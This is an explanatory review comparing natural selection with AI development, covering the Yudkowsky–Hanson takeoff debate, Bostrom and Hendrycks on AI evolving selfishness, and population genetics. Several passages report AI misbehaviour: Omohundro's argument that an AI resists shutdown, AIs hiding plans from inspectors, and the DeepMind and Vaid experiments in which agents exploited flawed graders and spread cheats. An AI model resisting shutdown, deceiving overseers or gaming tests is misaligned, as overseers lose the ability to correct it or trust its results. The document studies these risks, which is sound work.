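Yudkowsky compares AI with natural selection in his argument about self-improvement. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes what an optimization process produces from the structure of the process. A cat is very complicated, but the process that produced it is simple, consisting of mutation, recombination and reproduction. Adaptations make further adaptations possible, but they rarely change how selection works. Yudkowsky's exceptions are cells, DNA and sex, which lets selection recombine genes from different parents.

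In the 2008 debate, he explains why there are so few exceptions. Any change has to help its bearers reproduce within the next couple of generations, or it will die out. Sex may speed up evolution over a thousand generations, but that can't be why it spread, and biologists still puzzle over the real reason.

Human progress has a similar limit. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, and a few, such as writing and the scientific method, change how people think. But the human brain has changed little since people began farming. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, could not rewire their brain to follow it. An AI that understood its own program could make that sort of change to itself, and the improved program could then look for further improvements.

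Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total return grows in a straight line, y = mt. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, the growth rate depends on how much you already have, dy/dt = my, and your return grows exponentially. He argues that past trends are a poor guide once the output feeds back into the process, though he doesn't think anyone can predict a self-improving AI by solving an equation like this. He criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil for extending the historical growth in computing power past the arrival of superintelligence, because that growth depended on human engineers thinking at human speed.

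Self-improvement can stall instead of accelerating. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once, but repeating the process gains nothing more. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own problem-solving rules, made some useful revisions and then stalled. Yudkowsky compares the threshold between stalling and accelerating to the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average and grows if it leads to 1.0006. He expects a self-improving AI either to stall or to accelerate sharply, since steady progress would need returns to diminish at just the right rate.

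Critics suggested that each improvement might be much harder than the one before. Yudkowsky again used evolution to answer them, arguing that selection on our ancestors was roughly constant, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns up to the human level. It doesn't establish what happens above that level or when a designer picks the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky calls the whole comparison "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

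### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied the day Yudkowsky's post appeared. He read Yudkowsky as claiming that growth speeds up most when something changes the optimizing procedure, and he checked this against history. The fossil record has about five dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, but perhaps only two of them changed the procedure. Human history also fit the claim poorly. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the first should have had by far the largest effect. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson concluded that an AI might be able to change its own procedure and still lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

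Yudkowsky thought Hanson had read too much into the post. In the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he answered that growth is a poor measure of optimization. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it can replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls. An innovation can also have huge effects without changing the optimization procedure, by opening up many possibilities. These points are reasonable, but they make his view harder to test. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change in procedure to cause a speed-up if earlier changes didn't coincide with earlier speed-ups. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past had contained the full feedback loop. Hanson later allowed that changes to the procedure may well be bigger than the average innovation, but he regarded this as only one of many things that determine an innovation's effect.

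Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how to reason about something unprecedented. Yudkowsky distrusted comparisons based on surface likeness and wanted to work from underlying causes. Hanson replied that every description leaves out some details, and that a good one keeps those that matter for the purpose. If a hammer and a mask have similar colours and textures, for example, that likeness matters when you want to hang the hammer on a wall, but not when you want to know how hard it is to carry. To predict AI, Hanson preferred concepts from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, while few other people had adopted Yudkowsky's concept of optimization. Yudkowsky objected that those researchers had only studied economies run by human beings, so their models treated the kind of mind running the economy as fixed, and AI would change that.

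Hanson and Yudkowsky each found a real weakness in the other's method. A well-tested model can fail when its assumptions no longer hold, and a new theory that fits almost any history gives little reason for confidence. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-designed AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10%.

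By the end of the debate, Hanson thought a lot depended on how many powerful insights into the design of minds remained to be found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he still considered nowhere near enough for the scenario Yudkowsky feared. He asked whether there was any evidence that natural selection had come across a dense series of such insights. Yudkowsky held that selection has nothing like insight and only tries small changes to what already exists, so neither side can learn much from its history about how many large shortcuts a designer could find.

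### The jump in human ancestors

Yudkowsky's remaining argument compares AI with the organisms that selection produced. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Our ancestors evolved these brains over millions of years, with no sudden increase in the strength of selection. Yet their tools became much more sophisticated within the last few tens of thousands of years, and people now do things that no chimpanzee can do. If gradual changes to the brain could lead to such a sudden gain in practical power, gradual work on AI might do the same, even if the AI never rewrites itself.

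He says in Hanson and Yudkowsky that this only "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence. A few million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up. The explanation also can't literally be one missing part, because evolution doesn't build a working machine around a part that isn't there yet. He accepts that this reasoning may not apply at all to AI that programmers build.

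Hanson explained the size of the human lead differently. When a useful change to the brain evolved in our ancestors, chimpanzees couldn't copy it, because useful genes rarely pass between species. Ideas pass between people, so the first farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours. He expected AI developers to learn from one another too, in which case AI could advance quickly without one project leaving the rest far behind. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can't install an AI's improved algorithms in their own brains. Both could be right, since AI systems might keep up with each other and still leave people behind.

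Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden jump in human abilities is no reason to expect one in AI. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope, an AI researcher, attributes the human jump to culture. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die and only their genes carry over, whereas humans also pass on part of what they have learned.

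He assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. In that time, selection adjusts the population's genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and the sudden gain came when learning that had previously been lost at death began to accumulate.

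Pope argues that AI training has no matching gap. It would have one if developers ran each learner through billions of steps, deleted it, and then made one small change to the design of the next. In practice, they put most of their computing power into a single large training run. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would not produce anything like the human jump.

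The figure of 100,000 is only a rough illustration, because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably worth more, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since even a hundredfold gap would have made culture look sudden beside genetic change. A bigger problem is that he doesn't fully explain why culture took off in humans and not in chimpanzees. If a fairly small change in the brain made the difference, there was a threshold after all. But today's AI has arguably crossed that threshold already, because developers train it on what people have written.

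Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AIs might do AI research or gather new training data for themselves, and either could create a feedback loop. He expects the gains to be less abrupt than the jump in human capabilities, and easier to prepare for because developers can experiment on existing systems. AIs doing AI research would be close to Yudkowsky's self-improving optimizer, and the case for taking that possibility seriously doesn't depend on evidence from evolution.

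## The view that selection will act on AI systems themselves

Some writers not only use evolution as an example to learn from but also worry that AI systems will themselves evolve. Bostrom described an early version of this worry in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Yudkowsky argued in the same decade that selection is much harder to start than people suppose.

### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom asks what could go wrong, even without a sudden catastrophe, if evolution kept producing more complex and intelligent beings. In his first scenario, people learn to "upload" their minds and run them as software. Uploads can copy themselves and hire specialised modules for particular mental tasks. One module does an upload's accounts, another puts its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module scans its goals and manages its life. Uploads that still do some of these tasks themselves are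 less efficient, so they gradually lose out to those that outsource everything. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits.

In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but have no fun. Humans enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because those tastes were adaptive in our evolutionary past. In a future economy, the fittest worker might do only dull, repetitive work.

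Bostrom thinks the rise in living standards over the past two centuries, which seems to count against such pessimism, depends on temporary conditions. Most people don't try to have as many children as they can, and children take years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would be adults from the start. Their numbers could double within days and keep growing until the average income was barely enough to live on.

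Bostrom also argues that play and art might not survive as ways of showing off, even though the peacock's tail has. He says that many such displays exist to attract mates, which beings that copy themselves don't need, and that these beings could prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them.

Bostrom considers two remedies, the first of which is to prevent ruthless variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could practically eliminate copying mistakes, but new combinations of modules, or ordinary learning, could still produce surprises. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. The second remedy is to change which traits selection favours, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. But a country that did this would be less productive than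 its rivals and would lose ground to them, so selection would then act between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. His examples include a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine and a widely shared moral code that enforces itself.

His list of possible singletons also includes a world dictatorship, so the remedy could be as bad as the problem. He claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either is likely. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) applies similar reasoning to competition among AIs, and suggests that AIs with no duty to respect human life and property might defeat the ones that protect people. It compares the unconstrained AIs to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that lost most of their genes in the laboratory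 because shorter strands copied faster.

### What selection needs before it can build anything

The opposing case begins with *Creating Friendly AI*, which claims that selfishness and the urge to dominate are products of evolution and that a designed mind need not have them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2019, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine* (2024).

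This is a good reason not to assume that every AI will want power. It is weaker for today's systems than for hand-designed ones, because today's systems learn from the writing of people, who have evolved drives, and might pick up some of those drives. It also does not address what would happen if AIs without such drives began to copy themselves and compete.

Yudkowsky took up that question in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger held that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be, and used Price's equation to answer:

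change in the average trait = covariance (relative fitness, trait)

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose half a population has a trait, and those members leave 3% more copies than the rest. The covariance is about 0.0074, so their share rises from 50% to 50.74% in one generation. If a gene saved the whole species from extinction, it would benefit members with and without it equally. The covariance would be zero, and the gene would not become more common.

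Yudkowsky argues that companies barely evolve, even though they compete and some go bankrupt. A spin-off only loosely resembles its parent company, whereas DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. If a company's great-great-grandchildren are nothing like it, the effects of selection can accumulate over four generations at most. Bankruptcy removes some bad designs, but human intelligence produced nearly all the complexity of the surviving designs.

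His other example is the nanodevice, a molecular machine that builds copies of itself. Engineers could encrypt its building instructions so that a single error would scramble all of them. A faulty copy would then fail to work, so selection would have no variants to favour. Evolution also needs frequent deaths to free up resources. Without them, even a swarm that consumed the whole Earth might go through only a few generations before it ran out of material.

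Yudkowsky ends with a list of conditions that are together enough for selection to build complex adaptations:

- There are things that replicate.
- They differ substantially from one another.
- Some leave many more copies than others.
- The same traits keep going with leaving more copies.
- Offspring inherit these traits accurately over many generations.
- New members frequently make up a large part of the breeding population.

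All of this has to remain true for many generations.

Today's AI models meet only some of these conditions. A company can make perfect copies of a finished model, but selection cannot act on identical copies. Successive models do differ, but engineers and training procedures produce most of the differences, and there have been few generations. At one new model a month, the 311 generations that a variant with a 3% advantage needs to take over would last 26 years, and by then the developers would probably have replaced the whole design. AI models are therefore more like Yudkowsky's companies than like bacteria. Software agents that copied and altered themselves without supervision would meet more of the conditions, since they could go through many generations quickly and pass on their changes exactly.

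But selection can also do harm without building anything complex. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined nanobots that keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them. If one mutation broke that circuit in a single nanobot, its descendants would multiply without limit. The commenter added that a rare type of space colonist could come to dominate the frontier by spreading fastest, without becoming more complex.

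Yudkowsky's argument doesn't refute Bostrom's scenarios, for much the same reason. Some of the people who upload themselves would already be ruthless, so selection would only have to make them more common. The conditions for that are much easier to meet than the conditions for creating ruthlessness, although the ruthless would still need to pass on their character and keep leaving more copies than others.

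### Self-preservation without selection

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI could come to protect itself without evolving to do so. An AI that chooses whatever action best serves its goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. It has similar reasons to acquire resources and to improve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the point with a joke, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Writers on AI risk now call the idea instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

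This argument doesn't require a population, copying or generations, so Yudkowsky's conditions don't apply to it. It also answers part of *Creating Friendly AI*, since a designed mind might lack an instinct for survival and still work out that survival is useful. But it assumes that the AI pursues its goal consistently and understands that people can switch it off. Such an AI would also shut down if that served its goal better, whereas an evolved fear of death can persist when it serves no other purpose.

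Boudry finds it strange that discussions of AI risk rely more on Omohundro's argument from instrumental convergence than on natural selection. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that selection is a proven way to produce selfish, aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in living things. He thinks instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. He is right about selection in animals, but the evidence from animals shows only what selection does once its conditions are met.

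### Hendrycks, and the reply from domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI will meet the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970: variation, inheritance and differences in the number of descendants. Hendrycks expects that many AI agents will exist with different abilities and goals, that businesses and governments will use and copy some of them more than others, and that developers will base new agents on the successful ones.

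He then argues that competition will favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at other people's expense, whatever they intend. A company that tells its AI never to break the law gives it fewer options than a rival that only tells its AI not to get caught. If the less scrupulous AI earns more, other companies will copy it or lose business. Competition will also push companies to hand more decisions to AIs and check them less, and an AI that is awkward to switch off will tend to stay in use. So even if some developers build considerate AIs, others may build ruthless ones that displace the considerate ones.

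Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit their temperament, and differ in how many puppies they have, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which no one chooses. They think AI is domesticated for now, because people decide which systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

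Their argument doesn't imply that domesticated AI is safe. Breeders have also produced vicious dogs, and an army might select AI weapons for deadliness. The outcome depends on what the people doing the selecting want and whether competition lets them act on it. Boudry and Friederich point out that commercial competition has not made flying more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, since passengers avoid carriers that crash, and regulators punish carelessness. Nuclear power has also become safer.

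These examples show that competition need not erode safety. They are less reassuring about AI, because a plane crash is obvious and an aircraft can't behave better when inspectors are watching. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI could understand what people are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but by Omohundro's argument, an AI with an ordinary goal might also hide its plans because it expects people to stop it if they find out. Boudry and Friederich set instrumental convergence aside as beyond the scope of their paper, and allow that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without natural selection.

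Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about one important case. They compare an AI that copied itself without human supervision to a domestic animal gone feral. They would expect such AIs to become selfish and resist being switched off if many of them varied and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They doubt that very intelligent AIs would leave their evolution to chance, since such AIs could plan it themselves. But if the AIs planned separately and still competed, those that planned only for growth could displace the others, which is the problem Bostrom described.

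Biologists have since drawn a similar distinction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they warn that AI could pass on what it has learned and improve its own design without waiting for useful mutations. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control. This demand is narrower than Bostrom's singleton but has the same rationale, that one uncontrolled population might defeat everyone else's precautions.

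### Selecting models with an imperfect test

Domestication is limited by how well breeders can judge what they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich mention potato growers whose new varieties sometimes turned out poisonous. Developers choose among AI models partly by testing them, and a model can score well on the tests and still do harm.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated selection acting on AI models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how much good or harm it does in the world, called its true value, and another for how good it makes the model look on a test. A belief is called deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm, though the simulated models don't intend to deceive anyone. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be the parents of the next generation.

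The quality of the test depends on ρ, the correlation between looking good and doing good. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ = 0.8, and 0% when ρ = 1. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. Selection raised the average share of deceptive beliefs to 34.7% with an uninformative test, while a perfect test left none. Stricter selection mainly made the population reach about the same outcome faster.

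A later version draws beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. When only 10% came from the deceptive group, 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Selection may not have caused the whole increase, because the final figure also includes beliefs from the other groups that happen to look good and do harm.

Eicher then added mutation, which occasionally replaces a belief with a random one. Under the strictest selection, mutation raised average test scores from 0.70 to 0.96. But the models were no better for the world, since their average true value was slightly lower under strict selection (−0.083) than under lenient selection (−0.058).

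Eicher also tried some remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value by 0.060. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to recognise harm cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores, which Eicher considers economically costly. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value by 0.122, and left scores about the same. Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

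The simulation shows how guided selection can go wrong, but not how often this happens with real AI. The simulated beliefs act independently, and Eicher chose how many would be deceptive at the start. None of the beliefs makes a model selfish or power-seeking, so the results don't support Hendrycks's specific prediction. But they show a limit to the comparison with dog breeding, because developers may be unable to remove a bad trait if their tests don't distinguish it from a good one.

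### Cheating that spreads among agents

In experiments with real AI agents, bad behaviour has spread through a group within hours or less. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. A method for exploiting the flaw spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had got the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

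Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested such spreading in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents could pass only by violating their instructions, which forbade them to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs and told them to report a task they couldn't complete.

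In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models Vaid tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

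Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. Vaid told one agent in each network to cheat. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

This is imitation, not natural selection among the agents, though it resembles an advantageous gene spreading through a population. Vaid's agents changed their behaviour individually after seeing what others had done. The settings of their underlying models never changed, and none of the agents reproduced, so in terms of Price's equation their traits had no covariance with reproduction. Yudkowsky mentions a biological parallel, in which better food makes a population taller without changing its genes.

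The cheat itself could be seen as a piece of culture that evolved as agents copied it from one another, but it faded too quickly to accumulate improvements over many generations. Agents copied it much more often when the record marked it as accepted, and a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. That is a selective effect, but hardly the beginning of complex adaptation. When the same conversation moved on to another problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

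Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or they may simply have found in the record a method that passed. There is evidence for both. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had no example to copy. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

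The difference between imitation and selection matters less for safety than for theory. Boudry and Friederich note that when AI developers borrow freely from one another, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. But borrowing can itself spread bad behaviour, as it did among Vaid's agents, and it does not require a new generation. Imitation can also be easier to stop than selection. When agents could see six teammates' work and the record left cheats unmarked, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after a warning from an honest teammate and 2 after a second warning. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, however, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

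Imitation could turn into selection if developers trained new models on work the grader had accepted, or kept only the highest-scoring agents. Cheating could then outlast the conversation in which it began. Vaid considers it an open problem whether an accepted cheat in a training set would have lasting effects.

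## How good an optimizer natural selection is

The comparisons so far assume that natural selection optimizes something, and several also assume that it is slow. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread, only partly supports each assumption. Selection can make a whole population worse off, and the speed limit Yudkowsky calculated for it did not hold when he tested it on a computer.

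### What selection maximizes

Fitness is the obvious candidate for what natural selection maximizes. The claim has to be that selection raises the average number of surviving offspring, because relative fitness averages 1 in any population. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher appeared to prove this. His fundamental theorem of natural selection states that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes. A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that average fitness can never fall.

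Fisher's theorem is easiest to understand through Price's equation, the covariance formula that Yudkowsky applied to companies. If the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with relative fitness becomes a variance, which is the theorem's result. But the full equation also has a term for changes in the trait between parents and offspring, and that term can be negative.

Suppose animals meet at random in pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave as their parents did.

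If 90% of the animals cooperate, a cooperator leaves 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring on average and a defector leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The population average is 2.89. Defectors therefore rise from 10% to 16% in the next generation, and the average falls to 2.82. After eight generations, fewer than 1 animal in 100 cooperates and the average is 1.02. The average approaches 1 as defectors take over, although a population made up only of cooperators would average 3.

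Fisher's theorem still holds for this population. If cooperators had gone on leaving 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6, the shift towards defectors would have raised the average from 2.89 to 3.00, as the theorem predicts from the variance. But every animal now meets fewer cooperators, so both types do worse and the average falls to 2.82. Fisher counted such losses as a deterioration of the environment, which for each animal includes the other animals. George Price explained in 1972 that the theorem covers only the change that would occur if the environment in this sense stayed fixed, so it guarantees nothing about how average fitness actually changes.

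The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2016 that neither Fisher's theorem nor later attempts to connect gene frequencies with optimal behaviour establish a general principle that selection maximizes fitness. He separates claims about a population's average fitness from claims about how well individuals do in their circumstances. In the game above, each defector does the best it can against the others while the population's average fitness falls toward its lowest possible value. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

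Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, makes a related distinction in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He thinks biologists can usefully treat an organism as an agent pursuing fitness, provided its traits all serve that one goal. He is more critical of treating selection itself as an agent that picks the best trait.

Some individuals can also have low fitness even when the population's average fitness is as high as it can be. One gene variant protects people against malaria if they have a single copy, but causes sickle-cell disease in people with two. Suppose, for illustration, that malaria reduces the number of offspring by 10% for people without the variant, and the disease reduces it by 80% for people with two copies. Selection then keeps the sickle variant at one in nine copies of the gene. No other frequency gives a higher average fitness, yet 1 child in 81 has the disease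 in every generation, because people with one copy can't reliably pass on that combination.

In *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, Frank (2009) proposes that selection instead maximizes Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply data distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity. Frank treats a population as capturing information about its environment, and shows that maximizing this information leads to Fisher's theorem. This may describe well how gene frequencies change, but it doesn't show that populations get better at surviving, since in the game the frequencies change quickly while the average falls.

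Biologists still find it useful to call selection an optimizer. In *Genetic information and biological optimization*, the theoretical biologist Michal Hledík (2024) calls it "the ultimate biological optimization process", but explicitly leaves aside cases where selection doesn't maximize fitness, a category that includes the game above.

### How long a variant takes to spread

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, measures the speed of selection by the time a helpful new variant takes to reach fixation, the point at which the whole population carries it:

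generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size and s is the selection coefficient, the variant's fitness advantage. With s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, the formula gives 768 generations. Making the population five times as large adds only about 100 generations, but a smaller advantage can add many more. A variant with a 1% advantage needs 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million, or about 69,000 years at 25 years per generation.

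The ratio of carriers to non-carriers of a beneficial mutation grows exponentially, like a colony of bacteria. In a population of size N, the ratio is about 1 to N when the first carrier appears and about N to 1 when one non-carrier is left. It has to grow by a factor of N², at a rate of roughly s per generation, where s is the mutation's fitness advantage, and that takes ln(N²)/s generations.

Standard population genetics gives slightly different numbers from Yudkowsky's 768, but of the same order of magnitude. Animals have two copies of most genes, so textbooks use 2N instead of N, which raises 768 to 814. The formula also assumes steady growth from the first copy to the last, but a variant that survives has usually had a lucky start, and the last few copies of its rival tend to disappear by chance. Allowing for these effects lowers 768 to about 620.

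Most helpful variants never reach fixation. A single carrier with a 3% advantage leaves 1.03 offspring on average, but if the number varies purely at random, more than a third of such carriers leave none. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1927 that a new variant's chance of reaching fixation is about twice its advantage, or 6% in this case (the exact solution is 5.8%). Yudkowsky points out that copying errors are so rare that a given mutation turns up only about once every hundred generations in a population of a million. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of reaching fixation, the average wait for one that succeeds is nearly 1,700 generations, longer than the mutation then takes to spread.

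The 2s rule fails when the advantage is tiny. In a population of N, a variant with no effect still has about a 1 in N chance of taking over by luck, so in a population of 10,000, an advantage of one in a million makes hardly any difference. Slightly harmful variants can also take over by luck. As Hledík notes, chance and mutation sometimes overwhelm selection, so selection is an imperfect optimizer even in a stable environment.

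### Traits that depend on one another

The delays add up for machinery with interdependent parts, which usually evolves one gene at a time. Suppose variant B raises fitness by 5%, but only in animals that also have variant A. While 1% of animals have A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, B's chance of fixation is 10%. Each step may take a thousand generations, which is why Yudkowsky allows millions of years for a complex new design.

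Variants that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time. A reader of the next post in the series, Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), gave the example of two variants on the same kind of chromosome, one with a 3% advantage and the other with 2%. Chromosomes swap sections during reproduction, so eventually one will carry both variants. That chromosome has an advantage of about 5% and spreads faster than either variant did alone. Selection can also act on variants that are already fairly common, for example when a change of climate makes them useful. There is then no wait for a mutation, and the variants take much less time to spread.

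### A speed limit and a 25-megabyte genome

The fixation formula gives how fast one variant spreads through a population. In the next post, Yudkowsky tried to find a limit on all the changes selection can make to a species at once. He was answering the objection that selection has run for 3.85 billion years, so even a slow process might have achieved more in total than human intelligence can.

He measured selection in bits, as he later did for optimization in general. If two parents have 16 children and only two live to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits. If half of each generation fails to breed, selection provides 1 bit. He put mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation. Many mammals have more than four young, which would allow more than 1 bit, but selection doesn't always keep the fittest. The whole gene pool has to share this one bit, so a strongly favoured variant leaves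 less selection for the others.

He argued that most of that selection preserves what is already there. When copying errors and selection are in balance, each new harmful mutation must eventually cause one death. A mutation that kills 1 carrier in 10,000 spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one. Protecting an unimportant piece of DNA therefore takes as much selection as protecting a vital one.

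In mammals, copying errors affect about one base in 10^8 per generation. If selection can correct only about one error per generation, a genome can't keep more than about 10^8 meaningful bases intact. Each base can store 2 bits, so the information that specifies a human being would have to fit into 25 megabytes. The whole genome has 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would have to be junk.

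Yudkowsky thought that mammals' ancestors had reached this bound long ago, and that selection had since been replacing old complexity with new. He credited the general idea to George Williams, and remarked that there is no reason to believe a dog is more complex than a dinosaur. The Human Genome Project's count of about 25,000 genes was well within the bound.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments, then reread the argument and decided it was much stronger than he had thought. He illustrated it with a long string of bits. At each step someone can fix one wrong bit, and then two bits chosen at random flip. Even if a wrong bit is fixed at every step, about a quarter of the string ends up wrong. Aaronson added that the bound could be tested, since it implied that no organism should have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA.

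His string model allows only one correction at a time. Another reader mentioned a paper by the physicist David MacKay that implied sexual species could do much better, and Wei Dai, a programmer, explained why with a small example. Two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Of their four children, two inherit 110 good genes and 90 bad, and the other two inherit the reverse. If the two with more bad genes die without breeding, each survivor has 10 fewer bad genes than either parent.

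Yudkowsky at first objected that having more correct bits in a genome isn't the same as having gained that many bits of information. But he found MacKay's reasoning "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a simulation to check. Each pair of simulated parents had four children with randomly mixed genes, and the better half of the population went on to breed. With an error rate of 0.1 per bit, Yudkowsky's argument predicted that selection could maintain 10 bits, but in the simulation it maintained 20.

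Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried error rates from 0.03 to 0.14, with 1,000 individuals and 1,000 bits each. The amount of information that survived rose with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the rate roughly quadrupled the amount. The result held when he ran the program for 5,000 generations instead of 300. At an error rate of 0.005, about 947 of the 1,000 bits stayed correct. When another reader switched the program to asexual reproduction, the results followed Yudkowsky's original rule.

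Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post advising readers not to cite his calculation. He maintained that only his own mathematics was wrong, and that the wider belief in some limit on complexity still stood.

### Why one death can remove many mutations

A later summary on the website LessWrong explains the correction with a square root. Suppose individuals have 10,000 harmful mutations on average, and sex has shuffled these at random. The number then varies between individuals much like the number of heads in a long run of coin tosses, with a standard deviation of about √10,000, or 100. If only the half with the fewest mutations breed, they have about 80 fewer than average. Selection has then removed about 80 mutations per individual in one generation, although only half the population failed to breed.

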